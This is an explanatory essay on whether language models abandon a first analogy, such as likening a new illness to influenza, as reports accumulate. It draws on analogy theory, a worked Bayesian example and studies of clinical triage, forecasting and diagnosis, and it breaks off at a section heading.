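# Do language models revise their first analogy as evidence about a novel event accumulates?

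## First analogies, comparison classes and what it means to revise them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People ask these models about events that are still unfolding, such as a disease outbreak, a bank run or a coup. When little is known early on, it is natural for a person or a model to compare the event to something familiar, likening a new illness to influenza or a bank run to the 2008 financial crisis. Later reports may fit that comparison badly. Do language models then drop it, and do they drop it at the right time?

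Someone who asks a model about a new illness on day two and again on day nine wants to know whom to protect, how long to isolate and which tests to trust. If the model is still using influenza as its analogy on day nine, all of that advice will be based on influenza, and it may read just as smoothly as good advice.

Governments have made the same kind of mistake. In July 2024 Baroness Hallett, presenting the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials had planned for influenza for years. Their only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and they neither applied nor adapted it when the coronavirus came. They also used SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2003, as a template. According to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*, the Inquiry judged this "a significant error", because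 it led planners to expect that a new disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. Covid-19 fitted neither template. This was more a failure to prepare than a failure to revise, but it illustrates the harm a poor comparison can do.

The known case, or kind of case, to which a model first likens a new event is its *first analogy*.

### How an analogy carries expectations

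The most influential account of analogy is *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), who called the familiar case the base and the new case the target. When people compare the atom to the solar system, they first pair the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, then apply statements about the solar system to the atom. They carry over relations between objects, such as a planet revolving around the sun, but not attributes of single objects, such as the sun being yellow. Among relations, they keep "more massive than" but drop "hotter than", because mass belongs to a connected system with attraction and orbit (if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would circle the planet) and heat does not. Gentner called this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle.

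The principle explains why a first analogy can create so many expectations from so little evidence. Suppose a doctor likens a new illness to influenza. Influenza has a short incubation period, so cases multiply fast. A wave therefore peaks within weeks, and hospitals need beds soon. If the doctor accepts the analogy, they will expect the same chain of events in the new illness, including the links that nobody has yet observed there. Psychologists call these expectations candidate inferences.

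The inferences an analogy suggests are only candidates. *Analogy*, an encyclopedia entry (Gentner, 2025), divides the use of an analogy into retrieving a past case, mapping it onto the new one and evaluating the result. An inference fails the evaluation if it contradicts what is already known about the new case. As more becomes known about an unfolding event, the inferences need to be evaluated again, and revising an analogy consists largely of this repeated evaluation.

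Retrieval is the weak stage of analogy because people mostly recall cases that resemble the new one on the surface, even when a case with the same underlying structure would be more useful. In an experiment by Trench and Minervino that Gentner describes, people had to argue a point about a situation that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% drew on the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Fever and a cough may bring influenza to mind in the same way. Recalling cases this way is sensible, since surface likeness and deeper likeness often go together, but it means people have usually chosen their first analogy by a rather weak test.

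"Analogy" is a slightly loose term for these comparisons. In Gentner's scheme, a comparison that carries over attributes as well as relations is literal similarity, and likening one respiratory virus to another is closer to that than to analogy. But there is no sharp line between the two, and both create expectations about features that haven't been observed.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models draw analogies as people do. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave people and models small puzzles, such as what goes with "kitten" if "dog" goes with X, "puppy" with x and "cat" with Y. The best models matched people in several conditions, but they were more sensitive to the order of the examples and struggled when an irrelevant example was included. Both weaknesses could matter for news, which arrives in sequence and is full of irrelevant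 detail. The puzzles only test whether a model can find an analogy, though, and a model that does this well may still be bad at abandoning one. Musker and colleagues also repeat a standing criticism of structure mapping, which is that it starts from cases someone has already described as sets of relations. In an outbreak, much of the work is figuring out which relations matter.

### From a likeness to a probability

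Calling the illness influenza-like also selects a set of past cases on which to base expectations, such as earlier influenza seasons and pandemics. This set is the *comparison class*, which forecasters and statisticians usually call a reference class. The choice of class can determine the estimated probability. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from records of women with the same gene mutation. Other doctors might have put her in a different category and reached a different estimate.

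A wide class of analogies tends to be a better guide than a favourite case. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) studied private-equity investment decisions and found that forming a reference class of analogies worked better than relying on a few that the decision maker knew well. But a single class may not be enough. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a forum post on forecasting, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters claim to know too much when they "stake their all on a single preferred reference class".

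*Anchoring* means that a judgement stays closer to an early piece of information than the evidence as a whole warrants. A judgement that stays the same because the evidence still supports it is not anchored. The effect is best known in psychology from experiments in which an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate towards it.

### What a model reads and what it reports

A model answers based on its *context*, which consists of the user's question, any news reports pasted in or looked up, and normally the earlier conversation, including the model's own answers. How it responds to that text depends on its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and the training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine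 how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, developers refine the model with methods such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

Adding a news report to a language model's context does not normally change its weights. If a model likens an outbreak to influenza on Monday and to SARS on Friday, its weights may be the same on both days, with more text in its context on Friday. Its pre-training data will have included a great deal about influenza but nothing about an illness that appeared last week.

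Many current models also write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. A model can therefore consider several possible matches and reject some of them within a single answer. Whether it does the same over a week of reports, after it has already told someone "influenza", is a harder question.

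Here, a model's *belief* means either the probability it states or the probability it gives to an answer in its output. The word implies nothing about inner conviction. These two probabilities are different, and researchers measure them differently. A researcher can get the model's stated confidence by asking how sure it is. Where the developer allows access, the researcher can read the output probability, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the permitted answers are A, B and C, the researcher can read the probability of each letter.

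Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only afterwards choose between giving a user the answer and replying "I don't know". Kumaran scored output probabilities and stated confidence by how reliably each ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Across four models that do not reason before answering, output probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and confidence stated on a labelled scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13, compared with about 0.02 for output probabilities. The result for stated confidence also held in four reasoning models. A reported confidence of 90% in influenza may therefore reflect the model's readiness to stand by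 that answer more than the strength of the evidence for it.

Output probabilities are not necessarily the right measure everywhere. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether they are better than stated confidence, and adds that which measure looks better can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical. Outsiders can get only stated confidence from many deployed models.

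### An illness in a port city

To say that a model left an analogy too late, one needs some idea of what "on time" would be. Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ is a piece of evidence. The prior, $P(H)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood, $P(E \mid H)$, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. With a few rival hypotheses, one can multiply each prior by its likelihood, then rescale the products so that they sum to 1. An *ideal observer* is a calculation of what someone who reasoned this way would believe given the same evidence.

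In an invented example, an unknown respiratory illness appears in a port city. From the first descriptions, an observer assigns a probability of 0.70 to an influenza-like illness, 0.25 to one like SARS in 2003, and 0.05 to none of the known kinds. The observer then receives three reports.

| Report | Likelihood if influenza-like | Likelihood if like SARS | Likelihood if none of these | Belief afterwards (same order) |
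|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.70 / 0.25 / 0.05 |
| 1. Most patients are over 60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 / 0.22 / 0.03 |
| 2. Influenza tests are negative | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.06 / 0.81 / 0.12 |
| 3. People without symptoms pass it on | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.24 / 0.31 / 0.46 |

For the report on age, the products are 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. They sum to 0.465, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03. The probability of influenza has risen slightly, from 0.70 to 0.75, so it would be a mistake to mark a model down for stubbornness if it keeps to influenza at this point.

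The test results put SARS ahead of influenza. Multiplying the earlier unscaled products by the likelihoods of these results gives 0.35 × 0.02 = 0.007 for influenza, 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for SARS and 0.015 × 0.9 = 0.0135 for the third possibility, which rescale to 0.06, 0.81 and 0.12. Influenza led SARS by 3.5 to 1 and now trails it by about 13 to 1. A model is anchoring if it started from these priors, accepts these likelihoods and still ranks influenza first.

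The first two reports together are 36 times as probable under SARS as under influenza, so an observer who began more than 36 times as confident in influenza as in SARS could update correctly and still consider influenza more likely. Philosophers disagree about whether such a starting point is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a subjective camp, which permits any coherent prior, and an objective camp, which adds requirements, such as spreading belief evenly unless there is a reason not to. Judging whether a model is stubborn requires knowing the probabilities it started with.

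After the report of silent spread, the products are 0.0035 for influenza, 0.0045 for SARS and 0.00675 for "none of these", or 0.24, 0.31 and 0.46 after rescaling. SARS falls sharply because in this example a SARS-like illness almost never spreads from people without symptoms. "None of these" is now the most probable, though still below half. Influenza rises from 0.06 to 0.24 because its main rival became less probable, not because influenza itself became more convincing. A model that abandoned influenza after the negative tests should now give it some weight again.

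Multiplying the likelihoods in this way assumes that the reports are independent given the kind of illness. Real reports often share a source, in which case the product overstates the strength of their combined evidence.

### "None of these"

If the observer had never considered a new kind of illness and had split all the probability between influenza and SARS, the same three reports would have led to probabilities of 0.44 for influenza and 0.56 for SARS. The right answer, a new kind of illness, would have stayed at zero whatever later reports contained, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

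Someone who considers only their initial hypotheses can become confident in a wrong one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests come back positive. If the inspector considers only those two hypotheses and starts with even odds, she should now think "careless" more than three million times as probable as "careful". Yet five positives are very unlikely in either kitchen, and she begins to suspect that the test strips are contaminated. She has to add that hypothesis herself, because Bayes' rule only adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses already under consideration.

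Their remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the ones listed", with a probability above zero. This follows what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. When someone works out a specific new hypothesis, its probability is taken from the catch-all, and the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same.

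The probability of negative influenza tests if the illness is "something else" depends on what else it is. Wenmackers and Romeijn hold that a catch-all has no definite likelihoods, and they decline to give it a definite prior either. The port-city table gives the catch-all definite values anyway, so its likelihoods of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 and its prior of 0.05 are stipulations. If "none of these" had started at 0.01, with the other two hypotheses in the same ratio, it would have finished at about 0.14 instead of 0.46. An ideal observer therefore gives firm guidance on when to leave influenza for SARS, but much softer guidance on when to leave both for something unknown.

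A user can also leave out the third option, for example by asking a model whether the illness is more like influenza or more like SARS.

### Changing the analogy or changing a number

A model can respond to bad news about the illness by keeping the influenza comparison and raising its estimate of the death rate. Or it can stop treating the illness as a kind of influenza, in which case its estimates of incubation, silent spread and the value of isolating the sick should all shift together. Only the second response revises the analogy. In the port-city table, that revision moves probability from one kind of illness to another, while raising the death rate changes a value within the influenza column.

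A model can revise its forecasts without revising its analogy, or the reverse. It might forecast a new illness's death rate accurately and still give isolation advice meant for influenza. It might also write that the illness "is not like flu" and leave every forecast unchanged. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models often moved their probabilities in the right direction but too little. A model that kept its old comparison class could produce this result, but so could one that changed class and then adjusted its numbers too little, so the size of the movement alone can't show whether the model revised its analogy.

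There are three views of what language models do with a first analogy. The first is that they keep interpreting new reports through it after an ideal observer would have dropped it. The second is that they switch to another comparison at roughly the point where the reports justify it. The third is that they *over-update*, revising more than the evidence warrants or in response to something that isn't evidence, such as a user's displeasure.

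## The view that models hold on to their first reading

A model that first treats an illness as influenza may well keep doing so after the reports favour something else. The analogy shapes what the model expects, so an ambiguous report will tend to look like confirmation. If the model can choose what to look up, it will probably look up whatever matters for influenza. Doctors make the same mistake, which they call premature closure, when they accept a diagnosis before checking it properly.

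The best evidence comes from medicine and forecasting, where researchers can reveal a case piece by piece and compare the model's answers with a reference, but none of it tests analogies directly.

### Triage from a growing conversation

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse asks what is wrong, takes measurements such as heart rate and decides how urgently the patient needs care. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could make that decision as the conversation went along. They gave the models the rules of the Emergency Severity Index, which most US emergency departments use, and had them rate urgency from 1 (most) to 5 (least).

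The six models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations, basing them on real hospital records with known urgency levels. Two experienced emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

In this study, researchers asked the models for their current judgement at five points in each unfolding case, called *checkpoints*. The first came after four turns of conversation, which cover the patient's reason for coming in (the chief complaint). The others came after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. For comparison, the models also rated the complete written records.

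Srirag and colleagues scored agreement with the true label by quadratic weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce, and it penalises an error by the square of its size, so rating a level 1 patient as a 5 costs sixteen times as much as rating them a 2. These are the scores on the simulated conversations:

| Model | Complete record | Opening exchange | Whole conversation | When free to choose the moment |
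|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |

If the models had used what patients told them, their scores should have risen towards the complete-record figures, but none came close. Five of the six scored lower on the whole conversation than on its first four turns, although only the two Qwen models fell by more than chance would explain.

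The last column comes from a separate test on 50 of the simulated conversations, in which the model could either give a label at each checkpoint or wait for more. Models usually committed after 25% or 50% of the later turns. Three clinicians did the same exercise and tended to wait longer. The best model reached 0.295, while the clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. (The paper's abstract gives 0.929 as the clinicians' top score, but its results table has 0.943.)

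So the later turns did contain the information, and people with fairly modest experience could use it. One of the three clinicians had worked in an emergency department for only three months.

### Does it matter that the complaint comes first?

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. Their main evidence comes from conversations they edited by deleting the opening exchange, moving it to the end, shuffling the turns, or deleting parts of the later conversation.

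At the first checkpoint, deleting the complaint lowered agreement by 0.03 to 0.21, and shuffling lowered it by 0.09 to 0.25. Deleting later parts had little effect at any checkpoint. Srirag and colleagues infer that whatever comes first determines the model's decision.

If models held on to their first reading, a bad opening should lower the score even after later evidence arrives. Here is how much each edit changed the score at the last checkpoint, when the model could see everything that remained. An asterisk marks a change larger than chance would explain.

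| Model | Turns shuffled | Complaint moved to the end | Complaint deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.025 | −0.018 | −0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.022 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.001 | +0.013 | −0.010 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −0.016 | −0.034 | −0.089* |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | −0.016 | −0.020 | −0.040* |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | +0.018 | −0.026 | −0.062* |

Shuffling the conversation or moving the complaint to the end did not reliably change any model's score. A model that anchored on whatever it read first would have done worse, because it would have started from something less useful. The models seem to benefit from the content of the complaint, wherever it appears.

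The content of the opening exchange matters less than the paper's title suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.392 on the opening exchange alone, about 0.327 on the rest of the conversation, and 0.346 on the whole conversation. One explanation is that later turns repeat information from the opening. When Srirag and colleagues asked the models to infer the complaint from the remaining turns, the answers were fairly close to the actual complaint.

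Anchoring should not be dismissed altogether, for two reasons. First, an average can hide changes in individual labels that cancel out. Second, each checkpoint used a fresh prompt that left out the models' earlier answers, which can strongly influence new ones. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026), raising the earlier risk estimate supplied for intensive-care patients from 10% to 90% increased a small model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on identical evidence.

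Still, the triage study is much better evidence that models fail to use later information than that they overweight earlier information. Either failure would lead a model to output "influenza" on day nine, but the two need different remedies. Putting the newest report at the top of the prompt might help a model that overweights whatever it reads first, but it would do little for one that can't combine the reports at all.

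A third possibility is that the models tend to choose middle labels. They put most patients at levels 2 and 3 and underrated the most urgent cases at every checkpoint. This tendency would keep scores flat even if the complaint had no lasting effect on their ratings.

### Simulated patients, reasoning and growing confidence

Simulated conversations may be easier to judge than real ones. A program that writes a conversation from a case with a known urgency level may include clearer clues than a frightened patient would give, which could help explain why the clinicians' agreement was nearly perfect. If so, the models' low scores are harder to attribute to the difficulty of the conversations.

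The models did better on the conversations that clinicians wrote, scoring between 0.42 and 0.64 on the opening exchange and between 0.48 and 0.63 on the whole conversation. Again, no model reliably improved, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out an improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gained 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.24.

Srirag and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main test, which might have kept the models from noticing when a later symptom changed what the earlier ones suggested. They therefore ran the test again with reasoning on, and the results were mostly worse. At the end of the simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.289 with reasoning and 0.346 without it, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.309 with reasoning and 0.332 without it.

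The study's oddest result also came from GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which scored 0.692 on the clinicians' conversations after the opening exchange and 0.405 after the whole conversation. The intervals overlap, so the drop may be noise. If the drop is real, GPT-5.5 replaced a good first reading with a worse one instead of holding on to it.

The last piece of evidence is about confidence. For the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Srirag and colleagues could read the probability of the true label directly. They report it as surprisal:

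$$S = -\ln p(\text{true label} \mid \text{conversation so far})$$

A higher surprisal means that the model assigned the true label a lower probability. Assigning equal probabilities to all five levels gives a surprisal of 1.61. On the simulated conversations, Qwen-3.5-27B's surprisal rose from 2.51 to 3.71, which means the typical probability it assigned to the true label fell from about 8% to about 2.4%. The other three open-weight models also started above 1.61, and their surprisal rose at every checkpoint.

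The later turns did affect the models' probabilities, but on average moved them away from the truth. That would fit *entrenchment*, a systematic tendency for beliefs to move further towards what was already believed, which the Martingale Score is designed to measure. But surprisal depends only on the probability of the true label, so it doesn't show whether the label each model favoured at the start gained probability, as entrenchment would require. Surprisal also rose less regularly on the clinicians' conversations, where it fell overall for the smaller Gemma model, from 4.64 to 4.04.

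### Forecasts after the news

Forecasting is closer to the original question because it involves real events and uses news as evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* introduced EvolveCast, a test built from 203 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events and revise them as things change.

Its designers found times when a forecaster had posted a comment, searched for news from the preceding week, and kept the article most similar to the comment. This gave 1,613 pairs, each with a question and an article. A model gave its probability before and after seeing the article, and the designers compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. Using the crowd rather than the outcome is sensible, since a forecaster who says 60% on the available evidence hasn't made a mistake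 just because the event then happens.

The paper concludes that models update too cautiously, but its results on direction are worse than that suggests. When each change was labelled up, down or still, the models' stated probabilities matched the crowd's direction in 22% to 35% of pairs, while random guessing among the three labels would match in 33%. Every model was further from the crowd after the news than before it.

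The evidence on how far models move is harder to interpret. The main measure is the squared difference between the model's movement and the crowd's, so it doesn't show whether the model moved too little or too much. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a later study of how models update probabilities, points out that the main text never directly compares how far models and people moved. The two are also on different scales. The researchers convert the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns certainty into about 0.73, while a model's highest rating counts as 1.

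The model also had less information than the crowd, since it was given only a headline while the crowd could read the whole article and anything else published that week. An ideal observer who had seen only the headline should often update less than the crowd did.

Further tests make it less likely that attachment to a first view explains the poor scores. In one, the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, instead of asking for a probability. The best model's agreement with the crowd rose to nearly 49%. It could often tell which direction the forecast should move but could not turn that into a probability.

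They also gave the models every headline since the question opened, in order, instead of only the latest. Agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 34% to 30% for one with 8 billion, even though a model that updates slowly might need the accumulated evidence. Both models also became more likely to change their forecasts when the crowd had not, which looks more like over-updating than holding on to a first reading.

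EvolveCast's models were all small by current standards, at 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Newer, larger models do use news. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. Each model forecast once from memory and again with access to material published before that date. On the paper's accuracy scale, always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Access to the material raised every model's score, by 3.4 points on average, and brought the leading models level with prediction markets on the questions that had a market price.

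That counts against the claim that frontier models ignore new information, but the models made each forecast afresh, so it doesn't show a model revising a view it has already given. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but with them it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Perhaps a model with a good first guess makes less effort to find reasons to change it. One recurring error was applying correct evidence to the wrong case, which is similar to drawing a bad analogy.

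*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models given outside sources tended to be more cautious than betting markets about events that were almost certain according to market odds. This only weakly supports the view, because a model that pulls every probability towards the middle will look cautious whatever its first reading was.

### Old training data is not a first analogy

The EvolveCast paper suggests that pre-training anchors models, and that a short news item can't outweigh everything they learned from it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, which describes a different problem from attachment to a first analogy.

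The simplest version of that problem is a chatbot that denies a surprising recent event. Without access to news, it may say there has been no outbreak in the port city. A news report should fix this, because the chatbot lacks a fact and hasn't compared the illness with anything.

A harder case is a chatbot that has the report and still treats it as a rumour or a hoax. Some resistance is reasonable, because a single report of something very unlikely is often wrong. If the chatbot keeps denying the event after ten independent reports, it is giving its training data too much weight, but it would have done so whichever report it had read first.

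With analogies, the two problems are easy to confuse. A model might compare an illness to influenza on day nine because influenza dominates its training data on respiratory illness, or because the day-one report made the illness sound like influenza. One way to tell these apart is to give the same model the same facts with a different opening. Since the training is the same both times, a change in the final answer would come from the opening.

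### The same patient with two different openings

Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, ran almost exactly that experiment. Their models played a doctor who could ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions and then had to name every condition the patient had. In one part of the study, each of 195 patients had two equally severe conditions, and the model interviewed each patient twice. Both interviews used the same underlying patient record, but one opened with symptoms of the first condition and the other with symptoms of the second.

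GPT-5.6 named the condition that opened the interview 65% of the time and the other condition 32% of the time. It named only the opening condition in 47% of interviews and both in 17%. Gemma 4 showed a smaller gap, 58% against 41%. Each condition opened some of the interviews, so a general preference for common diseases can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence for the view, ahead of the triage study's, because the researchers changed the opening and the final answer changed with it.

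In other interviews, with four open-weight models, they also found part of the mechanism. The interviewing model asked mostly about the condition it met first, so the evidence itself became lopsided. After each turn, they gave the transcript so far to a fresh copy of the model, which had no access to the interviewing model's hypotheses, and asked which conditions the transcript supported. In the copy's answers, the opening condition led an equally severe second one by 8 percentage points at the start and by 16 at the end, though the second figure is uncertain (the interval runs from 2 to 29).

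A model that searches for its own news could go wrong in the same way. If it likened an outbreak to influenza, it might look up antivirals and vaccine stocks, find plenty about both, and never see the report that people without symptoms are spreading the illness. Each update could still be sensible given what the model had read.

Better questions would not prevent every error, because GPT-5.6 also made mistakes when it had the full record. Kesmen and colleagues gave it the records of a separate set of patients with respiratory conditions, and it named exactly the right pair in 26% of the cases with two conditions. A simple statistical classifier got 79% from the same records, although it had the advantage of being trained on patients from the same generator.

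Unlike in the analogy case, the opening condition in the experiment was always correct. GPT-5.6 failed to add a second diagnosis, but it never had to give up the first. Influenza and SARS are rival explanations of the port-city illness, and a model that is bad at considering two conditions together might still be able to replace one with the other. GPT-5.6 also ran with reasoning switched off, so a reasoning model might do better.

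### Right disease, wrong level of detail

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, from a first clinic visit to detailed genetic results. The models had to request each piece of information. Of the 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66%) were still not fully right in the last round.

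This is weaker support for the view than it seems, because the standard rose between rounds. A model could get full marks early on for naming the broad disease, while the last round required the genetic subtype and risk group. This is also why about half of the diagnoses that started out fully right no longer counted as fully right by the end. Braitsch and colleagues read the answers and found that models had mostly identified the right kind of disease but had failed to make the diagnosis more specific.

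In one case, models first diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disorder, then correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia after later results. They got only partial credit because they left out the full classification, but the case should count as a successful revision of the first reading.

Part of the problem was that the models obtained only 26% of the available information in the last round, which contained the genetic results, compared with about 57% in each of the first two. In an outbreak, the equivalent would be a model that correctly identifies a coronavirus in the first week but never gathers the evidence to determine which one it is or how it differs from SARS. Its comparison class would be too broad, and its advice could be badly wrong even though its first analogy was sound.

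The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. These numbers are small, but *DERELAB* (2026) found a similar spread on logic problems. It supplied new facts over several turns, which sometimes changed the right answer. In conversations where the answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time and Qwen3-32B 48%, while GPT-5-mini and Gemma-4-31B each did so at most 5% of the time. Gemma-4-31B was also one of the models whose triage scores had stayed flat from the first checkpoint to the last.

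## The view that models follow the evidence

On the opposite view, language models mostly revise their beliefs as an ideal observer would. New evidence shifts their beliefs in the right direction, and does so more consistently as models become more capable. When a model seems to revise its beliefs too little, it has often answered before the decisive evidence arrived, or it began with a strong expectation that was reasonable at the time.

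### Checking a model against Bayes' rule

Testing whether a model obeys Bayes' rule requires its prior, likelihoods and posterior, which is the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) read all three from models' output probabilities. One item is about a speaker's favourite novelist. The possible answers include Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker likes to read "social observers".

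The researchers measured the prior by giving the model some opening conversation and the words "My favourite author is", then recording the probability of each name. They measured the likelihood by stating that the favourite author was Austen, adding "I prefer reading", and recording the probability of "social observers". They then did the same for Shakespeare. They measured the posterior by stating the reading preference first and recording the probability of each name again. Each measurement used a separate copy of the model, so no answer could influence another.

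For any two answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the model's own likelihoods imply an expected update, which can be compared with the update observed:

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)} \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \ln\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

Under Bayes' rule the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them, here over 6,460 combinations of answers, evidence and opening conversation. These are the results for the smallest and largest models in three of the five families:

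| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 70.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

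The coefficient rose with model size in almost every case, and its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906 across all the models. This is the best evidence that updating improves with scale, although the largest model had under 15 billion parameters and none of the models had been post-trained. Imran and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, using a different measure, found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

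A correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, and every model's updates were less than half as large as its own likelihoods implied. In the port city, the negative tests moved the ideal observer from favouring influenza by 3.5 to 1 to favouring SARS by about 13 to 1. A model that moved 0.482 times as far in log-odds, the average for the largest Qwen model, would favour SARS by 1.8 to 1. At 0.295, the figure for the smallest Falcon model, it would still slightly favour influenza. Updates that are too small can therefore delay a switch without preventing it. Imran and colleagues don't know why the updates were small, but the shortfall was larger when the model assigned a low probability to the wording of the evidence.

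*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which reuses the coefficient, points out that it is also a measure of self-consistency. A model that wrongly believes influenza patients often test negative will hardly react to negative tests. A doctor would call that stubborn, but the model would score well because its reaction is consistent with its belief.

The main objection to this view also applies to the test by Imran and colleagues. They compare answers in pairs because the list of possible answers is endless, so their test can't show whether a model allows enough for the possibility of an answer nobody listed, such as a new kind of illness in the port city.

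### Evidence against an answer

A model has to respond to evidence against an analogy in order to abandon it, and older models responded to such evidence less reliably than to supporting evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with no supporting text, with the correct text, and with altered versions of it. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 with no text and 0.986 with the correct text. It fell to 0.875 when they replaced every sentence with a conflicting one. It fell further, to 0.861, when the text belonged to a different question, although an irrelevant text should have made no difference.

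When the correct text was kept and conflicting versions of half its sentences were added, confidence was 0.977, nearly as high as with the correct text alone. That could be a failure to notice counterevidence, or good judgement about which sentences were false.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle confirming evidence well and disconfirming evidence inconsistently. However, they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave after reading the text. If conflicting text led a model to change its answer, high confidence would then apply to the new answer. The result gives reason to doubt that models handle disconfirming evidence reliably, but it doesn't show that they stick to their first answers.

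### A biased start and enough coin flips

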